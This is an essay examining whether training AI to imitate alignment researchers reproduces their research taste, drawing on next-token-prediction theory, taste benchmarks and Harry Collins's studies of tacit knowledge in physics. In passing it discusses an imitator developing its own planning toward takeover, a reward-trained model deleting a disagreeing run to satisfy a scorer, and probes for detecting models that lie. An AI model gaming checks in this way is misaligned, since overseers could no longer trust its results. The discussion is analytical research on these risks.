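# Whether imitating researchers reproduces research taste or only surface output

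## The proposal to imitate researchers, and how imitation training works

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, even as the systems grow more capable. Some people in the field want AI to do much of this research. They would train systems to act as human alignment researchers would, run many copies at high speed, and use the results before anyone builds a system too powerful to control. The most direct way to train such systems is imitation learning, in which a system learns to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation.

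The plan's value depends on what systems learn by imitating researchers. Experienced researchers have what their colleagues call taste, the ability to choose well among problems, approaches, next steps and interpretations before anyone knows the outcome. A system trained on their papers and working records might acquire this taste, or it might learn to write abstracts, proofs and experiment code that look like theirs while choosing no better than a beginner would.

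### The proposal and its appeal

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that working out how to safely build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might take a lot of work, and that people might have to do it fast. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that time could run short because AI systems will probably become helpful for alignment around the same time as they get better at the research that makes AI more capable.

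In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith describes a milestone he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea he takes from Jan Leike of Anthropic. The milestone is the safe automation of alignment research at the level of top human experts. This target is deliberately modest and doesn't require superintelligence. The gain comes from speed, since a developer can run such a system fast.

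A human-level imitator is a system that does a researcher's work about as well as the people it learned from. *Project "MIRI as a Service"*, a forum post named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, gives the crudest recipe for building one. It proposes collecting everything a researcher ever wrote, training the best available language model further on those writings, and repeating the process when a better model comes out. Josh Clymer offers a more careful version in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Developers could sample the brightest people from every ideological camp, train agents to predict their actions, and let the agents do research and debate for a long time. Clymer argues that trusting the simulations is at least as good as trusting the people, to the extent that the simulations are faithful, so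 the argument depends almost entirely on how faithful they are.

Supporters like imitation mainly because a good imitator does roughly what people do, and human behaviour is familiar. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans in that position would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one. Training a system to be indistinguishable from humans therefore discourages such behaviour.

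David Krueger questioned this in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). He argued that human decisions come out of planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them should develop its own planning process, close to the human one but perhaps not the same. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world just to be sure of reaching a goal, and that a system clever enough to plan a takeover is clever enough to notice the difference. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano raises a less dramatic worry that is harder to dismiss because it applies to every system anyone can build. When a system cannot match the human exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates the human.

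That worry concerns usefulness more than safety. Almost nobody tries to seize the world, so even a rough imitator has plenty of examples of restraint to learn from. But few people, even among professional researchers, can tell which of ten plausible experiments will matter. An imitator could learn the restraint without the research judgment, and many fast copies of it would then produce papers that somebody still has to check.

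Clymer describes a related fear, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". On this view, developers want help from AI because they do not know how to make powerful AI safe, so systems that learn from them will repeat their bad ideas and produce slop. One commenter under Clymer's post defines "slop" more narrowly, as work whose faults are subtle enough that a reader has trouble telling it from good work. Reviewers can reject obvious failures quickly, but slop of this kind would take up the expert time that the proposal is supposed to save.

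### Next-token prediction as imitation

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, begin as imitators. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, a model processes a vast body of mostly human text in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure compares this with the token that the author actually wrote. The score is the prediction loss:

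L = −Σ log p(token | preceding text)

The sum runs over the tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. A token adds almost nothing to L if p is close to 1, and a lot if p is small. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower L.

A researcher's notebook might contain the line "The two runs disagree, so rerun the baseline", where the baseline is the standard method the researcher compares a new one against. If each word is one token and the model starts predicting after "so", it might give "rerun" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.8 and "baseline" 0.25. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, which add up to an L of about 2.30. If training raises the probability of "baseline" to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, L falls to about 1.61.

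One reason to hope imitation can teach taste is that a model may have to learn something about when careful researchers suspect their baselines in order to put more probability on "baseline" in the right places and not elsewhere. But if the notebook had contained "so publish the better one", the same training would have made that continuation more likely, because L doesn't measure whether a choice was good. L also gives no extra weight to the words that express a choice. The same gain in log probability lowers L equally whether it comes on a stock phrase or on the one word that decided what happened next, and research writing has many stock phrases.

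Developers still watch this number closely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and in the notebook example it starts at about 2.2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models (models fresh from pretraining) over time and suggested using it to track AI progress.

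There is a mathematical reason to think that a low enough loss would bring taste along with it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning. In behaviour cloning a developer records what an expert does in each situation and trains a system to make the recorded actions likely. With text, the situation is everything written so far and the action is the next token. Now let r be any measure of the quality of a finished text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

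average r of the copy ≥ average r of the expert − D

where D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here between the texts the copy produces and the texts the expert produces. If 60% of the expert's research plans succeed and D is 0.05, at least 55% of the copy's plans succeed. Since r can be anything, it can be the soundness of a research choice, and the inequality holds even though nobody has defined taste or mentioned it in training. With more data D shrinks towards zero, and the length of the texts does not slow it down.

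This result requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduce the expert. That condition fails if the model is too small, or if the expert acted on information the model never receives, such as a plot on a screen or a remark over lunch. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some model is within a small distance ε of the expert, but next-token training settles on one whose squared distance grows with the number of tokens H, roughly as ε²H, up to a ceiling. If ε² = 0.0001, the squared distance is, up to a constant factor, 0.01 after a hundred tokens and 1 after ten thousand, where the inequality no longer guarantees anything.

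They also prove that every training objective built by adding up per-token losses faces this kind of growth in the worst case. Other estimators avoid it in principle but require too much computation to be practical. These are worst-case results, not measurements of real language models. Still, a research project runs to far more than ten thousand tokens. The guarantee also covers only situations drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which is an awkward restriction for research because it aims to produce something new.

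### Papers, traces and decisions

What a system can imitate depends on what somebody wrote down. A finished paper might reduce the notebook episode to "We confirmed that the baseline reproduces published results." That sentence omits the disagreement between the runs and the two days the researcher spent suspecting the wrong thing. A model trained on papers learns to predict how researchers describe their work after they know the result.

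A trace is a record of work in progress, such as a notebook, chat log or code history. It shows disagreements, wrong guesses and reruns in the order they happened, so a model trained on it has to predict each step from what the researcher knew at the time. This is much closer to the situation in which a researcher exercises taste. Traces also contain a lot of noise and error, which a faithful imitator will copy.

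Recorded decisions are traces that keep only a situation and a choice, such as a reviewer rejecting a paper or a team leader picking one experiment out of four. Almost all the training loss is then computed on the choice, though the reasons behind it are often missing. People disagree about how much judgement any of these records contains. Yudkowsky thinks that words show only the outer layer of human thought. Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, replies that children learn to think from much the same material.

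Anthropic extracted decisions from traces in this way for *When AI builds itself* (2026). It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which saw the rest of the session, judged whether the human's step or the model's was better. Anthropic used these moments as a test. They would be poor training data for a plain imitator, because it would learn the detours.

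### Outcome-based training

Imitation training on any of these records needs a human example at each step, but outcome-based training does not. The system tries something, a test or a scorer grades the result, and training makes what the system did more likely if the grade was high. In the notebook case, a developer might let a model try a hundred ways of continuing, run the code from each, and reward every attempt after which the two runs agree. Rerunning the baseline could earn the reward, but so could deleting the run that disagrees if the scorer checks only for agreement.

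Outcome-based training can find moves better than any in the human record, which imitation has no direct way of doing. It can also find moves that no researcher would make, so the argument from a known human range no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents whose developers train them for competence rather than likeness to humans. Outcome-based training also needs a result that someone can grade soon, such as whether software passes a test. It may take years to learn whether a research problem was worth choosing, and experts may still disagree.

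Current frontier models combine imitation with outcome-based training. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning. Post-training can include more imitation, on selected examples, as well as reinforcement learning, the usual form of outcome-based training. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists research among the kinds of task on which OpenAI trained the underlying model, and code review among its software engineering tasks. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

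Results from such a model are therefore hard to interpret as evidence about imitation. When the model picks a good experiment, the skill may come from human text, from rewards, or from rewards that sharpened something already present in the text. A bad choice is also ambiguous, because post-training can teach habits that a base model would lack.

### Two hypotheses

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals. A month later, in its system card for Opus 5, the company judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. *When AI builds itself* allows that research taste might be one more ability that AI systems fail at for a time and then become good at, or that more computing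 power and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

Both concern models with mixed training, so we need narrower versions of the question about imitation. One hypothesis is that a model can predict good researchers well only by learning the judgement behind their choices, so imitation reproduces their taste as well as their style. If so, base models with a lower loss on research records should also be better at choosing among research directions whose results came out after the models' training data ends.

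The rival hypothesis is that wording, format and familiar moves account for most of what there is to predict in researchers' writing, so a model trained to imitate it reproduces their surface output but not their choices. If so, as the model's loss falls, experts who read its proposals should rate them more highly, but the share that succeed when carried out should stay the same.

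## What research taste is, and how to tell it from its appearance

To decide between these hypotheses, we need to be able to recognise good research choices regardless of how well somebody writes about them. Taste covers the choice of problem, approach, next step, and which results to trust or abandon. People usually think of the problem first, but a project with a good problem can still go wrong at any of the later choices.

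### Four choices in one small project

A researcher with two months and a modest computing budget wants to help people catch AI systems that deceive their users. She could write another set of questions that tempt models to lie, or she could look inside a model for signs of lying. Plenty of question sets already exist, so she decides to look inside a model. She may not know for years whether she chose a good problem.

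She trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally and predicts whether the model's statement is a lie. Probes take little compute to train, and she will know within days whether hers works. She gets her training data by instructing a model to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely.

In the second week, the probe classifies 96% of new statements correctly. But every false answer in her data followed an instruction to lie, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction. Instead of trying a larger model or starting the paper, she spends a day writing 100 test cases without any such instruction. In half of them, the model lies for other reasons, such as to win a simulated negotiation.

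On these cases the probe does no better than chance. She has trained forty probes, one for each layer (stage of computation) in the model, and one of them still scores 62%. But the best of forty probes guessing independently at random would score about 61% on average, because each one's accuracy over 100 cases has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. She abandons that layer and also stops trusting the 96%. Someone with worse judgement could have treated the 62% as a lead and spent the remaining six weeks on it.

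The extra test proved useful after a day, while the choice of problem may take years to do so. Researchers therefore get much more practice at choosing next steps than at choosing problems, and a trace of their work contains many more choices of next steps for a system to imitate.

### What published definitions cover

*Research Taste*, a tag page on the forum LessWrong, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Most researchers would recognise this definition, but it leaves open what makes a line of inquiry productive.

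Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations to settle that. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, where the impact of a paper p is

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of citations the paper gains in the first year after publication, c₂(p) in the second, and so on, and E is the expected value. In practice they have to work with citations over a limited period. To measure judgement, they take pairs of papers from the same field and period and count how often a system picks the one with the larger I. They measure a system's ability to propose ideas by the average I of the follow-up ideas it generates from existing papers.

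This definition lets anyone check the answer. But Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citation counts reflect the visibility of authors and labs, the prestige of the venue and network effects more than the quality of the research. Comparing papers from the same field and period doesn't remove these influences. Citations may also miss useful work. If the researcher with the probe publishes a short note on why her 96% meant nothing, it might save several teams a month each but get only four citations.

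*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Reading matters because it shapes the other two choices. Like the citation definition, this one covers only decisions made before the first experiment. Trehan and Chopra come closer to covering work in progress, since they ask which direction a project should pursue next given its goal and its results so far.

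None of these definitions includes deciding which results to trust, so a system could do well on all of them and still have published the 96% figure.

### Originality and execution

Taste is different from originality, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because people praise both in the same researchers. An idea can be original and still not be worth pursuing. For example, nobody has trained a lie-detecting probe only on statements about medieval fish prices, but there is no reason to do it. Researchers with good taste also often choose unoriginal work, such as repeating a famous, widely relied-on experiment that nobody has checked.

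Zhong and colleagues sensibly measure the diversity of ideas separately from their resemblance to human research. The diversity score rises as a system's proposals share less with one another, so a generator of random proposals could score very high.

Execution is how well someone carries out a choice. An excellent programmer can build a flawless probe for a pointless question, and a bug can make a good idea fail. Suppose badly executed ideas never work. One researcher picks ideas that work 50% of the time when executed properly, and her team executes 60% of them properly, so 30% of her projects succeed. A colleague picks ideas that work only 40% of the time when executed properly, but his team executes 90% of them properly, so 36% of his projects succeed. Someone who judged their taste by these success rates would conclude that his is better, even though she picks better ideas.

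### Three tests

An agreement test checks whether a model makes the same research choices as experienced researchers. Trehan and Chopra built one from 19 machine learning papers. Each of its 80 questions gave a paper's goal and main results, along with two possible next directions. The paper's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. Because an option's position often affects a model's choice, each model answered every question twice, with the order swapped. The eight models chose the authors' direction both times on 45% to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They chose the other direction both times on 15% to 36%.

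Trehan and Chopra do not treat the original authors' choice as correct, and their pilot with people supports that decision. Ten participants made 95 choices on a subset of the questions, with the options for each shown in only one order, and agreed with the authors 61% of the time. "Future work" paragraphs are also a doubtful record of taste, because authors often fill them with whatever they didn't have time to do.

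Another of their checks reveals a bigger problem for agreement tests. In 64 of the 80 questions, the authors' direction was closer to the project description on a simple measure of text similarity. A program that always chose the more similar text would therefore agree with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models, without doing anything we would call judgement.

A population test measures whether many proposals from a model, taken together, resemble what a research community goes on to do. It can catch a failure that no single proposal would show, such as three hundred sensible proposals that are nearly the same. Zhong and colleagues had AI agents write proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared these with papers from 2026. They split each idea into its contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan.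 For each 2026 paper, a language model checked which of these parts also appeared in any of the five most similar proposals.

Rare matches count for more. If a fraction p of the human papers share some part with a similar human paper, that part has weight −log₂ p. In code generation, about 25% of papers share a problem in this way but under 4% share a research plan, so a matching problem has weight 2.0 and a matching plan has weight 4.8. This makes it hard to score well by naming popular problems. Zhong and colleagues set the standard for a good score by comparing the human papers with one another in the same way, and even researchers in the same area rarely have the same plan.

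An outcome test measures whether the directions a model chooses turn out well when someone carries them out. This comes closest to what we want to know, but it is slow and expensive. The same teams should carry out the model's choices and the human ones without knowing which are which, so that differences in execution don't affect the result. The test also needs more projects than most funders would pay for. If human choices succeed 30% of the time and the model's 40%, it takes about 350 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

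Success can be hard to define. A long shot with a one-in-ten chance of a large payoff can be an excellent choice, even though it will usually fail. Citation counts are easy to use, but they reflect what other researchers chose to build on or mention. Judging a choice by its citations is therefore closer to checking later whether a very large panel agreed with it than to measuring its outcome.

### Where the tests disagree

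A system that writes fluent, plausible proposals but can't tell which would work may still do well on the agreement test if experts rate its proposals, because good writing makes a vague plan look considered. Its fluency helps less if it has to choose between two equally well-written directions. It may also pass a population test that looks only at problems and motivations. An outcome test should expose it, but a competent team that receives a vague proposal will fill the gaps with its own good choices, and the system will get the credit unless somebody records what the team changed.

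A system that only follows fashion is harder to tell from one with taste. If it read everything the big labs publish and correctly predicted what everyone will work on next year, it would pass an agreement test and do very well on a population test. Its outcomes might even be respectable, since popular directions often produce results. But people would have done that work anyway, so its outcomes should be compared with what would have happened without it. If the system can also run the experiments, it produces those results sooner, which has some value when time is short but doesn't help if the whole field is working on the wrong problem.

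A researcher may propose an idea that every reviewer rejects but that proves right ten years later. She fails the agreement test, and her proposal matches nothing in a population test. Only an outcome test can show that she was right, and only if somebody funds the experiment. At the time of the rejection, she looks much like the many people whose rejected ideas are bad.

Zhong and colleagues recognize that unmatched proposals could be overlooked opportunities, so they had reviewers rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often. Their ratings are decent evidence about the average proposal, but they can't show whether a researcher who disagrees with expert opinion is right, because the ratings are themselves expert opinion. The reviewers also gave the lowest ratings to the model whose proposals matched the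 most human ideas, so even in ordinary cases, proposals can resemble human ideas more closely without being better.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Somebody can also talk like a practitioner and understand what practitioners say, yet be unable to do the work. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, call this fluency interactional expertise, and a person can acquire it through long conversation with specialists without practising the specialism. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. The distinction matters for language models because they learn from words and may be tested only in words.

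Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea to an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman with severe disabilities from birth who had become completely fluent through conversation. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but still denied that computers could be intelligent, because he thought nobody could socialise them.

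Collins and Evans used this to develop a "strong interactional hypothesis". It holds that the most fluent outsider could in principle be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test involving language alone. They offer it as a bold conjecture and admit that they did not really believe it when they began looking for its limits.

Collins tried the test on himself. He had spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. By his own account in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read the answers, without names, and tried to say which were his. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as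 the real physicist.

Collins took a larger test in 2015, after years of less contact with the field. It had eight questions, such as what a detector gains from being underground. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work also answered them. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32, without knowing who had written it.

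| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists could tell who knew the field and who didn't, and they judged Collins to be one of those who did. Markers who were new to the subject could hardly tell anyone apart. When Collins later asked an optical physicist and a particle physicist to mark the answers, the particle physicist's marks were close to random. An agreement test therefore needs judges who know the specialism, and physicists from a neighbouring field may not be enough.

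These tests had generous rules. In the first one, the organisers banned mathematical questions, removed signs of personal style and told the judges to concentrate on substance. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, complains that a single mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist. The reviewer would also rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test, because experience of doing physics should count for more than a qualitative grasp of what the specialists care about. The 2015 marks are some evidence against his view, since physicists from neighbouring fields did much worse than Collins. But answering eight questions is a different task from refereeing a paper, and both tests involved the same unusually dedicated sociologist.

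They give some support to the idea that language can convey judgement. Collins also marked everyone's answers, and he ranked the groups much as the physicists did, so he had learned to recognise good answers as well as produce them. For one question he had to compare two detector designs, which is close to choosing an approach. But the physicists already had views on all of these matters, and nobody asked Collins to decide which experiment to run next when no one knew the result.

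Two episodes from Collins's fieldwork show more about judgement than the tests do. Around 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to build full-size detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already shown low enough noise, so a detector a hundred times as long would reach the target because of its extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the large version would need to get more light into the instrument. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could add new noise, although he considered this a routine engineering matter. Collins had identified a result that might not carry over to the larger detector, but he was building on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist.

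When he later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated dispute with the physicists. Collins and Evans call that attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided". He had learned from conversation which doubts were worth raising in an argument, but apparently not how to produce the analysis.

The fourth choice, which results to trust, depends on knowing how credible specialists consider a researcher to be. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he claimed to have found years before. When Collins asked around, he found he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that specialists treated the paper as if it didn't exist. Yet it looked respectable, and in 2015 it passed the automated screening of the main physics preprint server.

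Collins says this ability to judge fellow experts is what he misses most since drifting away from the field. He can fill a technical gap with a few emails, but learning whom to believe takes years. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list physicists' reasons for ignoring a different fringe paper. Several concern its origin more than its argument, such as never having heard of the journal or the author. Such cues save time and are usually reliable. A system could learn to copy these judgments without learning any physics, and it would then reject the dissenter along with the cranks.

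The comparison with language models is also imperfect because Collins learned by talking with physicists, who could correct him and argue back over coffee, lunch and dinner. He and Evans mean this kind of spoken exchange when they write that language can convey an understanding of practice, and a model that learns from papers gets much less of it.

### Reading results from models with mixed training

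Even a perfect test of taste would not show whether a model acquired its taste from imitation or from rewards. Tong and colleagues, for example, start with models already trained on human text, then reward them for correctly predicting which of two papers has more citations. The models improve, but because the improvement comes from the rewards, it doesn't show that imitation alone would have produced the same judgement.

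We can learn more from a failure. If a model trained with both imitation and rewards still chooses badly, then imitating the data that developers now use has probably not given it good taste. This conclusion may not hold if later training suppressed an ability that the base model had, for example by rewarding safe and agreeable answers, or if the test used a poor prompt.

As an invented example, suppose we think imitation is as likely to reproduce taste as not. If it does, a finished model passes a good test 90% of the time, because later training or a bad prompt hides the ability in the other 10%. If it doesn't, rewards alone still get the model through 60% of the time. A pass then raises our confidence that imitation reproduces taste from 50% to only 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. If training and prompts instead hide a real ability 30% of the time, a pass raises our confidence to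 54% and a failure lowers it only to 43%. A failure is therefore strong evidence against imitation only if somebody has looked for hidden ability.

Trehan and Chopra took the 169 cases in which a model had chosen against the authors in both orders and repeated them with four different prompts. The models kept between 67% and 80% of these choices on average, depending on the prompt. Most of the rest became inconsistent rather than switching to the authors' side, which suggests that rewording the original prompt would not have made the models agree with the authors much more often.

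One of the new prompts asked which direction the original researchers would choose, rather than which the project should pursue. It made GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 switch to the researchers' choice more often than any ordinary rewording did. Apparently, these models can predict some human choices that they don't make by default, an ability that a developer could use to build an imitator. If an experimenter had asked only for the model's own recommendation, they would have missed this ability and might have blamed imitation.

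Running the same test on a base model and on the finished model built from it would isolate imitation more directly. If the base model already chooses well, rewards cannot explain it. Base models tend to continue a document rather than answer a question, so a fair test would give them an unfinished research log and see what they write next. The correct continuation must also date from after the training data ends, because otherwise the model may have read what the researchers did.

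## Whether the written record contains researchers' judgement

A base model can continue an unfinished research log well only if it can learn how from earlier logs and papers. If researchers' writing doesn't reflect their judgement, training on more of it won't help. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a 43-point list explaining why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

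### Yudkowsky's argument

He states it in one short entry, which breaks down into four claims:

- Words trace only the outer surface of human thought.
- The thinking underneath is not open to imitation, and nobody can put it into any dataset.
- It is therefore hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words or anything else that people can read.
- A system might escape this limit if it were powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences" that figure humans out, but it would then no longer work as imitated human thought.

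By "powerful", Yudkowsky means a system that could perform some enormous feat, such as preventing everyone else from building dangerous AI. A human-level imitator only has to do work that people already do, so his conclusion doesn't strictly rule it out. His claims about words and datasets would still count against the proposal, because taste seems to belong to the part of thought that people don't write down. Yudkowsky gives the example of his own ability to notice lethal difficulties without anyone arguing him into it, which is "opaque" to him and which he doesn't know how to train into others.

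The exception considerably weakens the case against imitating taste. Suppose a system works out why a researcher abandoned one experiment and can then predict which she will abandon next. Anyone who wants good research choices would call that a success, whatever goes on inside the system. The drawback is for safety, because the argument that imitators behave like people is weaker if a different kind of mind produces the imitation. Krueger had a similar worry about learned planning. So the case against imitating taste has to rest on the claims about words and datasets.

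### Knowledge that people cannot state

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, is usually cited for the claim that some knowledge cannot be put into words. The infed.org article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell". In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi argues that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that no firm rules settle whether a proposed solution is right. If he is right, scientists cannot fully explain how they choose problems or decide which results to trust.

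His explanation is that people attend from many clues to the whole that the clues form, and lose track of the clues. We can recognise a face among a million without being able to say how. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve of radius r, where

r ∝ v²/a

Here v is the speed and a is the angle of imbalance. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it does not help a beginner stay upright. Polanyi describes scientific intuition as a similar ordinary skill, "for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right". This is close to what researchers mean by taste.

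Polanyi therefore supports the claim that words leave much out. But he also gives reasons to think that a dataset might hold the rest, because people in his examples regularly acquire knowledge that nobody can state. Medical students learn to read X-rays of the lung by looking at them for weeks. He also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon learned to anticipate the shocks from these examples and outcomes, without a stated rule, but they couldn't identify the syllables that set off their reaction.

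Polanyi also remarks that chess players enter into a master's thought by replaying his games. The record of a game is only a list of moves, which fits easily into a dataset, but it has two advantages over a research paper. It includes the mistakes, which a paper usually omits, and anyone who knows the rules can list the moves the master could have played instead. A paper's readers can only guess at the alternatives.

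Polanyi would refuse to ascribe thought to a machine, however perfectly it reproduced a person's outward actions. The proposal to imitate researchers requires a machine to reproduce only outward actions, namely the researchers' choices. Whether a machine can learn those choices from a record is a separate question from whether the record contains enough to learn from.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

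Before he studied gravitational-wave physicists, Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, after two years of secrecy. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories.

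Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a long period. Intermediaries didn't help unless they had built a laser themselves. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one work.

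Some of the missing details were mundane. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

In other cases even the successful builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, but a third filed them roughly to shape and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The equations were correct but didn't specify how little precision was needed.

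This is good evidence that the papers of the time were not enough to build the laser from, but weaker evidence that no written record could be. Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something and never enough to let others do it. Some of the contact was by telephone, so people could put at least part of the missing knowledge into words when asked. Collins also warns that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well, and he doesn't claim that nobody could ever build the laser from print.

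Most of what the papers lacked was skill in execution rather than taste. The two overlap in knowing which of many variables matter. A builder who suspects the wiring will choose a better next step than one who spends six months on the electrodes.

### One measurement, as reported and as done

A later case from Collins's fieldwork contains more decisions that we would call taste. The quality factor of a crystal measures how long it rings after being struck, and builders of gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a high quality factor. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere could get above about 50 million. Collins watched physicists in Glasgow learn the Russian method from a visitor he calls Checkhov (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, 2001). In June 1999, they finally measured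 a value above 100 million.

The table sets an invented but conventional report of such a measurement beside the decisions that Collins describes.

| What a paper might report | What the experimenters decided | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|
| "We hung the crystal on a greased silk thread." | Glasgow had used steel piano wire. The Russians had tried other silks and got lower values. They knew that tungsten wire could do better still, but it was hard to clamp, so they saved it for final runs. | Approach |
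| "The thread was short." | Glasgow had used lengths like those planned for full-size detectors. Checkhov used the shortest he could, because a short thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. | Approach |
| "We took the final reading at very low pressure." | Glasgow had pumped out air for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov halved this for exploratory runs, because a poorer vacuum was good enough to learn from. | Next step |
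| "The quality factor was above 100 million." | After a morning of runs that agreed on a lower value, Glasgow would have been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result. | Which results to trust |

Even if every sentence in the left-hand column is true, a reader would not learn from it when to stop believing a consistent result. Checkhov had good reason to persist, because friction and other losses make the reading too low, while very few faults make it too high, so agreement among low readings proves little. In another experiment, the same persistence could mean rerunning the measurement until it gives the answer you want.

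Some of the method was already in print. A book by the Russian group recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and included a drawing of a very short suspension. But Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The book gave little indication that these details mattered.

The laboratory notebooks contained more. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found that only some people's skin produced suitable grease. Their notebook therefore had entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". The group also spent three weeks trying 20 combinations of suspension on a piece of Russian sapphire without reaching the value that Checkhov had promised. He then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that he had misremembered that piece.

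Collins distinguishes five types of knowledge that pass through personal contact:

- Tricks that somebody conceals or has no room to publish.
- Details that neither side thinks to mention, because they are concentrating on different variables.
- Things that a person must point to or feel, such as the right amount of grease.
- Habits whose importance nobody has recognised.
- Abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that people exercise without understanding how.

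Collins found no transfer of the last type in the sapphire case, since both groups already shared the general language of physics. Researchers could write down the concealed tricks, as well as the unmentioned details and unrecognised habits once somebody noticed them. But he thinks neither words nor photographs convey how much grease to use. This is less of a problem in research on AI systems, where the instruments are programs and the measurements are already numbers, although a researcher may still struggle to say why one graph looks suspicious.

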